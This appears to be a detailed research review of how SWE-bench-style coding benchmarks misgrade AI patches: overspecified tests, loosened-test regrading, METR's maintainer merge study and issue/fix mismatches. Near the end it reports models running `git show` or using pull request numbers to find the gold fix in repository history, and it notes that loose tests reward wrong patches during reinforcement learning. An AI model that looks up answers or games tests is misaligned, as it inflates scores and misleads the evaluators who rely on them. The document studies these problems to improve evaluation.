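
One wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a task's tests are too weak. A patch that fails may simply be wrong, so its failure counts against the tests only once someone has established that the patch is correct. *Decided or Open?* points out that a test can show that a patch is wrong but never that it is right, so someone has to compare the patch with the issue, which is often only a few informal lines.

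That is why most evidence of false rejection comes from experts who read tasks and judged whether a correct patch could fail. Aggarwal and Hu went further. They loosened tests that two AI models had flagged as overspecified, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them.

### Two Django repairs that fail

Slak's *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError* reported the bug behind the task django-16667. Django has a form element with separate menus for day, month and year. A visitor can bypass the menus by typing values into the web address, and the year 1234567821345678 crashed the page. Python's date function can't handle a number that large and raises an OverflowError, which Django did not catch. Slak described the crash and its cause and attached a patch, but he didn't say what the form element should return instead, and nobody discussed this in the comments.

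For impossible dates such as 31 February, the old code caught the error that Python raises and returned the submitted numbers joined by hyphens. The obvious repair for oversized numbers is to catch OverflowError in the same place. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) examined the patches of fifteen AI systems and found that thirteen did this. For the oversized year in the hidden test, such a patch returns "9223372036854775808-12-1". The gold patch returns "0-0-0" for any oversized number, and the test requires exactly that text. None of the fifteen systems resolved the task.

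In django-13794, the tests depend on where the developer made the repair. Paroz, in *add filter is unable to concatenate strings with lazy string*, reported that Django's `add` template filter returns an empty string when it should join ordinary text to a lazy string. A lazy string is an object that Django converts to text only when the text is needed, for example to translate it into the visitor's language. One repair is to convert the lazy string to text inside the filter, which passes the filter's own tests. The gold patch instead made Django's lazy objects support addition in general, and the repair inside the filter fails a hidden test that adds two lazy integers.

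The gold patch is arguably better engineered, since it also helps code outside the filter. But Paroz mentioned only the filter and only text, so a developer who repaired just that would have fixed the reported bug.

### Would every correct fix pass?

Aggarwal and Hu asked a general question about cases like these. Suppose competent developers on the project wrote correct fixes from the task description, without seeing the tests or the gold patch. Would all of those fixes pass the fail-to-pass tests? A fix counts as correct only if a competent developer could plausibly write it from the description and it handles closely related inputs, not just the reported case.

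Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, answered this question for each task with a score from 1 to 4.

| Score | What the tests require | Would every reasonable fix pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaviour that the description states almost word for word | Yes |
| 2 | Also details that a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error | Yes |
| 3 | One visible result among several valid ones, such as an exact message or order | No |
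| 4 | A particular way of writing the fix, such as a private function or an unmentioned name | No |

The models saw only the description and the tests. They listed the tests' requirements and marked those that the description or an existing convention had settled. For each of the others, they tried to describe a reasonable fix that would violate it. One such fix was enough for a score of 3 or 4, even if the model expected most developers to choose what the tests require. Like the human reviews, the score therefore measures whether the tests could reject a correct patch, not how often they do.

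A task was flagged only if both models gave it a score of at least 3. Hiding the gold patch was meant to stop the models from treating the developer's choices as the natural ones. They also couldn't see the rest of the code, which is a drawback because an existing convention there might settle a detail. In a trial on 138 tasks, showing the models the gold patch changed five flags, and rerunning the same instructions without it changed six, so the patch made no clear difference.

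### Testing the judges on known cases

To measure how often the two models were right, Aggarwal and Hu collected 344 tasks that earlier evidence had classified as faulty or good. They developed their instructions on 138 of these and kept 206 for a final check. All three of OpenAI's 2024 annotators had rejected some of the faulty tasks for unfair tests, though they found the issue clear. The other faulty tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro, and researchers had later repaired them because their tests were too narrow. All three annotators had approved the good tasks, and at least 90% of the 30 leading systems had solved them with patches that differed from one another.

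| Tasks in the final check | Number | Flagged by both models |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, from SWE-bench | 67 | 65 (97%) |
| Faulty, from SWE-Bench Pro | 45 | 35 (78%) |
| All faulty tasks | 112 | 100 (89%) |
| Good, from SWE-bench Verified | 94 | 4 (4%) |

GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 17 of the 94 good tasks, and requiring agreement reduced these false alarms to four. Even those four are debatable, because in each the tests require something the description leaves open, such as the order of a list or an exact error message. Nearly all leading systems happen to make the choice the tests require, but a correct patch that made another choice would fail.

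All 206 tasks were clear cases. The check doesn't show how the models perform on the many tasks whose tests OpenAI's annotators disagreed about.

Across whole benchmarks, the models flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of the public tasks in Pro. Correcting the Verified figure for the measured error rates gives 21% to 23%, depending on the detection rate used and assuming that the models do as well on borderline tasks as on clear ones. Flagged tasks had the highest score more often in Pro (115 of 258) than in Verified (39 of 117), which means that Pro's tests more often prescribe how to write the fix.

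### Why systems fail the flagged tasks

The 30 leading systems on Verified resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Part of this gap exists because flagged tasks tend to be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu compared tasks that OpenAI's annotators had estimated would take similar amounts of time.

| Estimated time for a human fix | Share of tasks flagged | Average resolve rate, flagged | Average resolve rate, not flagged |
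|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 58% | 16% | 68% |

The gap exceeds 50 points in every row, so difficulty, as the annotators judged it, can't explain most of the gap. But the low resolve rates don't show that the failed patches were correct. A vague issue leaves more unsettled details for the two models to flag and more ways for an AI system to misunderstand what the user wanted.

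### Loosening the tests

Aggarwal and Hu next changed the flagged tests to see which failed patches would then pass. They took the 30 leading systems' patches that had failed at least one fail-to-pass test but no pass-to-pass test. An overspecified fail-to-pass test can't explain why a patch fails a pass-to-pass test. On flagged tasks, 90% of the failed patches had failed only fail-to-pass tests, compared with 51% on tasks that neither model had flagged. The selection left 2,186 patches on 108 flagged tasks.

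Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests. It had the description, the gold patch and both models' explanations of what was wrong, but none of the patches its edits would affect. Its instructions were to loosen only checks on details the description leaves open. For example, it could replace a check for an exact error message with a check for the type of error, or compare two lists without regard to order. It could also decline to edit the tests if it judged them fair.

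Aggarwal and Hu accepted the edited tests for a task only if they met three conditions:

1. At least one fail-to-pass test still fails on the old code.
2. The gold patch passes every test.
3. AI patches that resolved the task before still resolve it.

Claude produced acceptable tests for 93 of the 108 tasks, typically by changing about eleven lines, and declined the other 15. Of the 2,186 failed patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the revised tests. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 52% to 69%, because patches for the same task tend to pass or fail together. Aggarwal and Hu also reran the original tests and did not count a patch if its recorded failure did not recur. On the flagged tasks that none of the 30 systems had resolved, 73% of the regraded patches passed.

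Loosening a test can let more patches pass even if the test was fair, so Aggarwal and Hu repeated the experiment on tasks that neither model had flagged. They told Claude that reviewers had found the tests fair, but made it loosen one requirement anyway.

| | Flagged tasks | Unflagged tasks, loosening forced |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with failed patches to regrade | 108 | 79 |
| Failed patches | 2,186 | 417 |
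| Tasks with acceptable loosened tests | 93 | 76 |
| Patches that then passed | 1,331 (61%) | 120 (29%) |
| Tasks on which no patch passed | 22 | 60 |

Five tasks account for 96 of the 120 patches that passed the loosened tests in the forced experiment. Aggarwal and Hu read two to four of these patches for each of the five. In four of the tasks, the patches they read repaired the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

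In another version, Claude received no explanations from the earlier screening and could leave the tests unchanged. It changed none of the tests for the 79 unflagged tasks but loosened them for 82 of the 108 flagged ones, after which 49% of the failed patches on flagged tasks passed. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two models that had flagged the tasks and so was partly repeating its own judgment.

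### How much a changed verdict proves

The three conditions protect correct patches better than they catch wrong ones. The only incorrect program they require the loosened tests to reject is the old code, and the original fail-to-pass check has the same weakness. Wu and colleagues recommend judging strengthened tests by both the wrong patches they catch and the correct ones they still accept. The loosened tests need to be judged the same way, but Aggarwal and Hu did not try them on patches known to be wrong.

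Even so, some of the newly accepted patches are convincing on reading. In django-11790, a user reported that the username field on a login form no longer included its maximum length in the page's HTML. The original test requires Django to store the number 255 internally, but a rejected patch stores the text "255". Both produce the same HTML, so the difference can't matter to that user.

Pylint-4661 shows why passing the loosened test doesn't prove a patch correct. The user wanted Pylint to stop storing its data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a Linux standard, which the issue describes as using `~/.local/share/` followed by the program's name. The original test requires the location for cached files instead. None of the 30 systems resolved the task, but all 30 patches passed after Claude loosened the test. One patch is correct because it uses exactly the folder the issue describes. But a wrong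 patch could also pass, because the loosened test accepts almost any full path that contains Pylint's name, including `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

Django-12308 is harder to judge. The issue is about displaying JSON, a standard data format, correctly on a read-only page. The original tests also cover a value that can't be stored as JSON, and the gold patch displays it as ordinary Python text. A newly accepted patch follows the method proposed in the issue but raises an error for this value. The error is a fault only if the page should ever have to display such a value.

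The forced experiment lets us estimate how many of the 1,331 patches were correct. We assume that all correct patches on flagged tasks pass the loosened tests and that wrong ones pass at the 29% rate seen on unflagged tasks. If x is the share of correct patches among the failed ones, then x + 0.29(1 − x) = 0.61, so x is about 45%. This estimate is rough because the confidence interval for the 29% runs from 13% to 45%, and the edits to flagged tests were larger. Still, it suggests that the original tests rejected many correct patches, though probably fewer than the 61% that changed verdict.

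### Effects on scores and rankings

If every newly accepted patch counted as a success, each of the 30 systems would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. In the forced experiment, the gain was only two to six tasks. Aggarwal and Hu treat the larger gains as an upper limit on the number of tasks each system lost because of the overspecified tests.

| System | Tasks resolved | Newly accepted | New total | Change of rank |
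|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 396 | 41 | 437 | 1 to 3 |
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 394 | 45 | 439 | 3 to 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 384 | 54 | 438 | 6 to 2 |
| JoyCode | 373 | 33 | 406 | 14 to 24 |
| mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 | 359 | 60 | 419 | 23 to 14 |

If all the patches in the new totals were correct, the original tests rejected about 8% of JoyCode's correct patches and 14% of those from mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2. False rejection therefore seems to affect some systems more than others, which can lead a benchmark to rank a worse system above a better one.

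One possible reason is that some systems write patches more like the developer's. Gerek and colleagues measured the share of lines added in the developer's patch that also appear in each system's successful patches. The share averaged between 26% and 38% for thirteen of the fifteen systems, 51% for the system built on Claude Opus 4.5, and 78% for a small model trained on similar tasks. They did not test whether this resemblance leads to fewer false rejections.

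The score of TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code depends heavily on the choice of tests. The same patches resolve 394 tasks with the original tests, 311 with the stricter tests from SWE-ABS and up to 439 with the loosened ones. Combining both sets of changes would give 356, or 71.2%, without running the stricter tests on the 45 newly accepted patches.

### When the fix and the issue don't match

Some tests are unfair because the task pairs an issue with a pull request that does not match it. In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) examined all 500 tasks in Verified, together with the developers' discussions, and found mismatches between the issue and the pull request in 68 (13.6%). In sphinx-10614, for example, the pull request resolves three issues, but the task description contains only one of them. An AI that solves the described problem may still fail on the other two.

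In 30 of the 68 tasks, the gold patch was incomplete or introduced a new bug. In 22, the pull request did more than the issue requested. In 18, people added to or changed the request in later discussion that the AI never sees. A few tasks belong to more than one group.

Mismatches were much more common among tasks that systems rarely solve. They affected 14 of the 34 tasks (41%) that none of 131 systems had resolved, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 systems had resolved. As with the flagged tasks, this is a correlation and doesn't identify which failed patches were correct.

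The 13.6% can't be used to estimate how many tasks reject correct patches, because an incomplete gold patch may come with tests that make the opposite error and accept other incomplete patches. The count also misses many strict tests. Wang, Xu and He list only one task, astropy-13033, whose tests require exact text missing from the issue, in this case an error message. Django-16667 isn't in that category, although its test requires "0-0-0".

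### Writing a correct patch to see if it fails

Researchers can also write correct patches themselves and run the tests on them, rather than look for correct patches among existing failures. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 17,861 tasks from three public collections used to train coding models. All the tasks had already passed the basic fail-to-pass check.

An AI agent based on Qwen3.8-27B studied each task, including its tests and gold patch. It then wrote wrong patches that a programmer could plausibly produce from the issue, and correct patches that worked differently from the gold patch. The tests accepted a wrong patch in 5,351 tasks (30.0%) and rejected a correct one in 3,143 (17.6%). Each task received only one verdict, so these groups don't overlap even if some tasks have both faults. Across the three collections, the share of tasks whose tests rejected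 a correct patch ranged from 8% to 23%.

One rejected patch is for walinuxagent-951, a task from the program that manages Linux machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A user reported that the command `waagent -help` leaves out the option `-show-configuration`. In the old code, the function `usage` prints the help text. The gold patch changes it to return the text instead, and the hidden test checks what the function returns. The agent's patch adds the missing option to the printed text. The agent ran the command and confirmed that the option appeared, but the patch failed the test.

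Here the command's output settles whether the patch works. In less simple cases, the verdict depends on the agent's view of which patches are correct, and nobody independently reran its experiments. The agent may also have failed to think of a correct patch that the tests would reject, so a task that passed this check could still be unfair.

Liu and colleagues also measured how loose tests affect training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and receives a reward when its patch passes. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 4,889 tasks with loose tests, and another on the same tasks after an AI agent had strengthened the tests. After 200 training steps, the copy trained with stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified, while the other reached at most 55.5%, even after 350 steps.

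The weaker copy had looked better during training. By step 250, it passed the tests in all eight attempts on 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the copy with stronger tests. The loose tests had probably rewarded some wrong patches. Liu and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests reject correct patches, so they did not run a matching experiment on them.

### Copies of the developer's fix that fail

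*Decided or Open?* checked the grading in a published archive of AI-written patches for bugs in Java programs by looking for exact copies of the developer's fix that were marked as failing. The patches came from the evaluation of a repair model called RepairLLaMA and included some from other models. The archive listed 201 of the 1,871 exact copies (10.7%) as failing.

Reruns confirmed that most of these failures were errors in running the tests. Of 80 recorded failures of copies, including some that differed only in variable names or annotations, 71 gave a clear result when rerun. Of those 71, 68 passed. Most other failures from the affected models were genuine, since 147 of 152 failed again.

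The error rate also differed between models. On 51 bugs for which both GPT-4 and the RepairLLaMA model had copied the developer's fix, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failing but only 2.5% of the RepairLLaMA model's. It recorded most of GPT-4's failures as compilation errors. These rates come from one archive and don't apply to SWE-bench, but they show that grading can reject correct patches even when the tests are fair.

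Rerunning the 80 failures took 0.8 hours of computing time and settled a comparison between two methods of choosing patches, which 34.7 hours of additional testing had not settled. The reruns established that some rejected patches were correct, which the additional tests could not do because they could only show that patches were wrong.

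## Project maintainers judge the patches that pass

Maintainers may reject a patch that fixes an issue if the code is hard for others to read, doesn't follow the project's conventions or changes more than it needs to. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, for which it asked maintainers whether they would merge patches that had passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified.

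### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by email, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI, which had run five models on the benchmark: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The models' test scores on the 95 tasks were close to their scores on all 500, so the selection was about as hard as the full benchmark.

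The maintainers reviewed 265 AI patches that had passed the hidden tests and 31 that had failed them. They also reviewed the gold patches for a random half of the tasks (47). METR uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project as it stood before the fix, so that the review would resemble the maintainers' normal work. It didn't tell them which patches came from an AI, though they might have recognised an old fix or an AI's style. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

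In some ways the review was more lenient than a real one. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had properly instructed the models to write any, and it removed debugging files the models had left behind. The maintainers could not run the project's tests or style checks on the old code, but METR told them the patches had passed an automated check. The maintainers saw several patches for the same issue in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient from one round to the next.

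### Rejecting fixes the projects had merged

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, or 32 of 47, although the projects had merged all of them. They still rated the gold patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and gave about 85% of them a rating of at least 80%. METR concludes that the last step to acceptance depends partly on personal judgment, which also limits how well any replay can reproduce a project's original decision.

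Reviewers disagree about correctness too. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 machine-generated patches, with five developers judging each one. All five agreed on only 118 patches, or 62%. The developers did not maintain the projects, so some may have lacked knowledge that a maintainer would have.

Maintainers who reject about a third of the human fixes will presumably also reject some AI patches that are just as good. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, the merge rate of the human fixes. A model with a merge rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%, and a model whose patches were merged as often as the human fixes would get 100%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human fix passes the tests.

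Dividing by 0.68 applies the correction for an imperfect grader, c = (p − a)/(1 − r − a), to the maintainers, with r set to 0.32 and a set to zero. This assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as they reject gold patches, and that they never accept a bad one. If they accepted some bad patches, the adjusted merge rates are too high.

### A gap of 24 points

The merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores after the adjustment (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points below without it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that the maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment.

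The maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the passing patches. METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches were unmergeable, even after allowing for disagreement among reviewers. The averages suggest that the unmergeable share was slightly smaller, about 42%.

The standard error of 2.7 doesn't include the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 gold patches, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points.

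METR also tried a looser definition of success, counting any patch that the maintainer placed at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. So some rejected patches were close to acceptance, but most of the gap remained.

The results differed considerably between projects. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

| Project | Adjusted gap, in points | Yearly gain in test scores minus yearly gain in merge rates |
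|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |
| All three | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |

Only 19 of the tasks come from pytest, and a single maintainer reviewed all its patches, so the large gap there may partly reflect that person's standards.

The last column shows whether the gap between test scores and merge rates grew as models improved. Over all three projects, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but this trend is based on five models and is not significant at the 5% level. When METR left out GPT-5, which did not lead the benchmark when it was released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence for a widening gap weak.

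METR also expressed the gap as a difference in time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The exact values are unreliable because the tasks in Verified don't vary much in length, so METR had to extrapolate. METR is more confident that the tests overstate the time horizon by a large factor.

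### What the tests could have caught

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting a patch ranged from poor style to failure to fix the issue. METR sorted them into three main groups, with a remainder that nobody had documented:

- Code quality: the patch is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's standards.
- Damage to other code: the patch breaks something unrelated to the issue.
- Core functionality: the patch doesn't resolve the issue correctly or contains bugs.

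If the maintainers were right, the hidden tests wrongly passed every patch that was rejected for damage or faulty functionality. Better tests could have caught these patches. Wang and colleagues caught such patches by running each project's full test suite.

Rejections for code quality are different, because the hidden tests check only what a program does. Two patches that behave identically get the same result even if one is much harder to maintain. Passing the harder one is not a grading error, but it means that a resolve rate of 60% is not the share of issues on which a project could merge the AI's work.

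The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 then gained few additional merges, though more of its patches drew complaints only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar resolve rates, passing on 61 and 63 tasks, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

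An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), suggested that the tests detect functional faults and little else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis, and passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff read 15 of the patches, one per task, and judged none of them ready to merge.

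| Fault | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems of code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Only functional faults were clearly rarer among the patches that passed. Four patches are too few to establish much, but it's unsurprising that tests of behaviour reveal little about documentation.

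One of the four passing patches added a function to stdlib that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The function passed all 26 of the developers' test cases, and METR considered its behaviour identical to the human version's. But the AI had ignored an existing function that did part of the work, added unnecessary input checks, and left the tests and documentation incomplete. METR estimated that someone would need 15 minutes to fix these problems. The average estimate for the four patches was 26 minutes, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours for a typical task.

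Reviewers in the August study judged none of four patches acceptable, compared with about 40% in the later study, but the human fixes in the August study were much larger, averaging more than 500 changed lines compared with about 17. The August reviewers also counted missing tests as a fault and were not maintainers of the projects.

Some of the maintainers' objections could be turned into tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) did this for requirements that reviewers had stated during code review, and ran these tests separately from the functional ones. In one example, a pull request to the Python library Pydantic added a way to control which extra fields the library includes when it converts data for output. A patch can add this feature and still not be compatible in the way the reviewers required. *SWE-Gate* reports that many AI patches passed the functional tests but broke such a requirement.

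### First drafts and older models

The 24-point gap applies to first drafts, because each model had one attempt and received no feedback. A human contributor can revise a pull request after reviewers object, and the gold patches are the versions that came out of that process. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. It expects that better instructions, or more work on how the models are set up, would remove many of the quality problems.

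The review also differed from real code review in ways that could have moved the result in either direction. Without automated checks, maintainers may have overlooked bugs they would normally have caught. They may also have recognised some gold patches and approved them for that reason, which would have raised the baseline and made the adjusted gap look larger than it was. The issues were old, and maintainers' standards may have changed since the original merge and may change again as AI writes and reviews more code. The study covered only four maintainers, three Python projects and one scaffold.

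The newest model in the review, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. METR's *Notes*, which lists its shorter publications up to mid-November 2026, contains no repeat with newer models.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest later evidence. It describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers built 150 tasks from their own projects and wrote down what a patch would need to be merged. Tests and AI graders then applied these criteria. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and the others receive a weighted score for quality. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

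These scores show that a leading model in mid-2026 still often missed maintainers' requirements, at least on tasks a vendor designed to be difficult. They don't show whether the gap METR measured has narrowed, because no maintainer read the individual patches blind, and a score of zero can mean that the code didn't work or that it worked but was unacceptable for another reason.

### One issue in 27

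For its main result, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the hidden tests. It gave two reasons. People had already screened Verified for unfair tests, and METR had shown maintainers 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues. Maintainers would merge a failed patch for only one of those issues (3.7%).

METR's figure is very imprecise and measures something other than how many tests are overspecified, so it does not necessarily contradict the evidence that many are. OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, and Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of Verified.

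One case in 27 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 19% for the share of such issues on which the tests reject a mergeable patch. That interval assumes a random sample, but METR's sample wasn't random, because the patches came from a pilot and a later check.

"Mergeable" is also a higher standard than "correct". One task in Lu and colleagues' benchmark is to write a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a multi-line warning and the old method for the rest. The user sees the right text, but the patch fails an essential requirement, because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. If hidden tests rejected a patch like this over an arbitrary detail, that would be a false rejection, but METR's check would not count it as one.

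The effect on the estimate could be large. The maintainers accepted only about 40% of the patches that had passed the tests. If they would accept the same share of correct patches that the tests had rejected, a mergeable rate of 3.7% would correspond to about 9% correct. The upper end of the interval, 19%, would correspond to nearly half.

The audits, though, count tasks on which a correct patch could fail, and OpenAI's covered only tasks that o3 had trouble solving. Aggarwal and Hu screened every task, so their results can be compared with METR's on the same tasks. They flagged 11 of the 44 Sphinx tasks, 8 of the 32 from scikit-learn and 3 of the 19 from pytest, for a total of 22 of METR's 95 tasks. That is 23%, the same share as in the whole benchmark. But a flag doesn't mean that any of METR's five models wrote a correct patch that failed.

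Aggarwal and Hu's regrading experiment allows a closer comparison because it counts patches. The 30 leading systems failed 3,838 times on Verified, and 1,331 of those patches (35%) passed once the tests had been loosened, though some of them were wrong. If about 45% of the 2,186 regraded patches were correct, as the control experiment roughly suggests, then about 26% of all the failures were false rejections. If maintainers accepted 40% of those, they would merge about 10% of the failed patches. At that rate, a sample of 27 would contain at most one mergeable patch nearly a quarter of the time, so METR's result is not surprising.

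The rate was probably lower for METR's models. They failed about 42% of their tasks, compared with 26% for the 30 leading systems, and a larger share of a weaker model's failures usually comes from real errors in its code.

The assumption still affects the size of METR's gap. METR's results barely changed when it corrected them using the 3.7% figure. But if maintainers would merge 19% of the failed patches, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12. The 40% acceptance rate for passing patches would not change, because it doesn't depend on the failed patches.

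## What a replayed score says about what would have happened

METR's maintainers reviewed patches for issues that their projects had closed long before. Nobody can go back and submit an AI's patch when the issue was open, so any claim about how it would have fared is an inference. The counterfactual validity of a replayed score is how well the score supports that inference.

People may take a score to answer any of three questions about a patch:

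- Would it have fixed the problem?
- Would the project have merged it?
- Does it behave like the fix that the project did merge?

The hidden tests come closest to showing whether a patch behaves like the merged fix, because a developer wrote them to accompany that fix. But they show this only for the inputs they contain.

### When the answers differ

A patch can behave like the merged fix without solving the problem. In the Flipt task, the developers used the wrong operator and the tests required the same mistake. A patch can also solve the problem in a way the project doesn't want. In scikit-learn-14520, making the `copy` option work would have resolved the user's complaint, but the developers had decided to phase the option out.

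Maintainers of live projects also sometimes merge fixes that don't work and reject fixes that do. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 attempts by AI agents to make open-source software faster. They reran 30 merged fixes, of which 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. In a small pilot, they also reran 23 rejected fixes, and six delivered what the agent had claimed. Speed is harder to check than most behaviour, so merged bug fixes may well work more often than merged speed fixes.

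Whether maintainers merged a fix depended less on its content than on the project's history with the agent. The acceptance rate rose from 31–37% to 70% as the agent's track record in the repository improved. An agent with a good record may also write better patches in ways the researchers did not measure. Still, we cannot say definitely whether a project would have merged a patch without specifying who submits it.

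*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) separates internal validity, whether a score reflects what a system can do, from external validity, whether that ability carries over to real use. Counterfactual validity requires both. If a model copies the fix from the project's history, its score misrepresents its ability. Even when the score does reflect ability, as with a model that writes correct but unmergeable code, it misleads anyone who wants to know how much of the model's work a project could accept.

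### From passing the tests to succeeding

To conclude from a pass that the system would have succeeded at the time, one has to assume at least five things:

1. The AI had the information that the developers had.
2. The tests treat all correct solutions alike.
3. The merged fix was right, and the project would make the same decision again.
4. One attempt can stand in for a process with feedback.
5. The AI did not know the later fix.

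On SWE-bench, the AI has less information than the developers had. OpenAI points out that issues and pull requests often came out of long discussions between maintainers and contributors, and the AI sees little of this. A pass is, if anything, more impressive as a result. On SWE-Bench Pro, the AI has information that nobody had when the work began, because the writers based the list of requirements on the finished fix. So a pass doesn't show that the AI would have reached a good decision from the original request alone.

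Developers usually write tests for the places where their own fix might go wrong. A patch that solves the problem in another part of the program can go wrong in places those tests weren't written to cover. A pass is therefore weaker evidence for an unusual patch than for a near copy of the developers' fix. The project's full test suite would have caught some of these failures before merging. It caught failures in 68 of the 877 accepted patches that Wang and colleagues checked.

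Behaving like the merged fix counts as success only if that fix was good, and in the Flipt task it wasn't. Another reviewer, or the same one on another day, might also have rejected the original fix, since METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes they reviewed.

**Feedback.** A benchmark grades one submission, while a project's maintainers can ask for changes. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that collections of live pull requests record the reviews and merge decisions that SWE-bench leaves out. Qi, Li and colleagues cite a study of pull requests written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Projects merged most of them, but nearly half only after people had revised the code. METR's maintainers accepted about 40% of passing patches as first drafts, and projects would probably have merged more after a round of comments. A resolve rate doesn't include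 the time someone would have had to spend on those comments.

The fix did not exist when a user reported the original bug, but in a replay the model may have memorized it in training, or it may be on the machine. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared models' scores in SWE-Bench Pro's public containers with their scores in copies with the same starting code but all later changes removed. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 6.87 points in the copies, from 57.45% to 50.58%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell 3.66 points and GPT-5.4's fell 3.32.

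Opus 4.6 had displayed the gold patch with the command `git show` on 4.67% of tasks, which is less than its drop in score. It may have found other fixes with different commands, and part of the drop may be chance variation between runs. GPT-5.4 also used `git show` on 5.33% of tasks, although Datacurve reported that this model never looked up a fix. Whether a model looks up fixes may depend on the tasks or on how researchers set it up.

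*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports the same leak in 300 tasks in several programming languages. Agents could use the pull request number in the task description to find the fix in the local history. After the researchers removed that history, none of eight models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Removing the history stops a model from looking up the fix there, but not from remembering it, as GPT-5.2 did with Django's `edit_only` parameter.

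The difference between a claim about the patch and a claim about the system also matters when the patch is copied. The patch would have fixed the problem, and the project would have merged it, because the project did merge that patch. But the system could not have copied it at the time.

### From failing the tests to failing

A failure is weak evidence about what would have happened, for a reason that doesn't apply to a pass. If the AI's patch had arrived first, the fail-to-pass tests would probably not exist in their present form. The developer wrote them together with the gold patch, and someone contributing a different patch would have written tests for that one. In pylint-4551, for example, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which a project that had merged a different solution would have had no reason to do.

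Most pass-to-pass tests check behaviour that the project already tested, so a patch that breaks one would probably have caused trouble in the real project as well. But on the SWE-bench Verified tasks where Aggarwal and Hu's two judges agreed on whether to flag the task, about 80% of the failed patches failed only fail-to-pass tests. These patches may still be wrong, but the evidence against them comes from tests written for a different solution.

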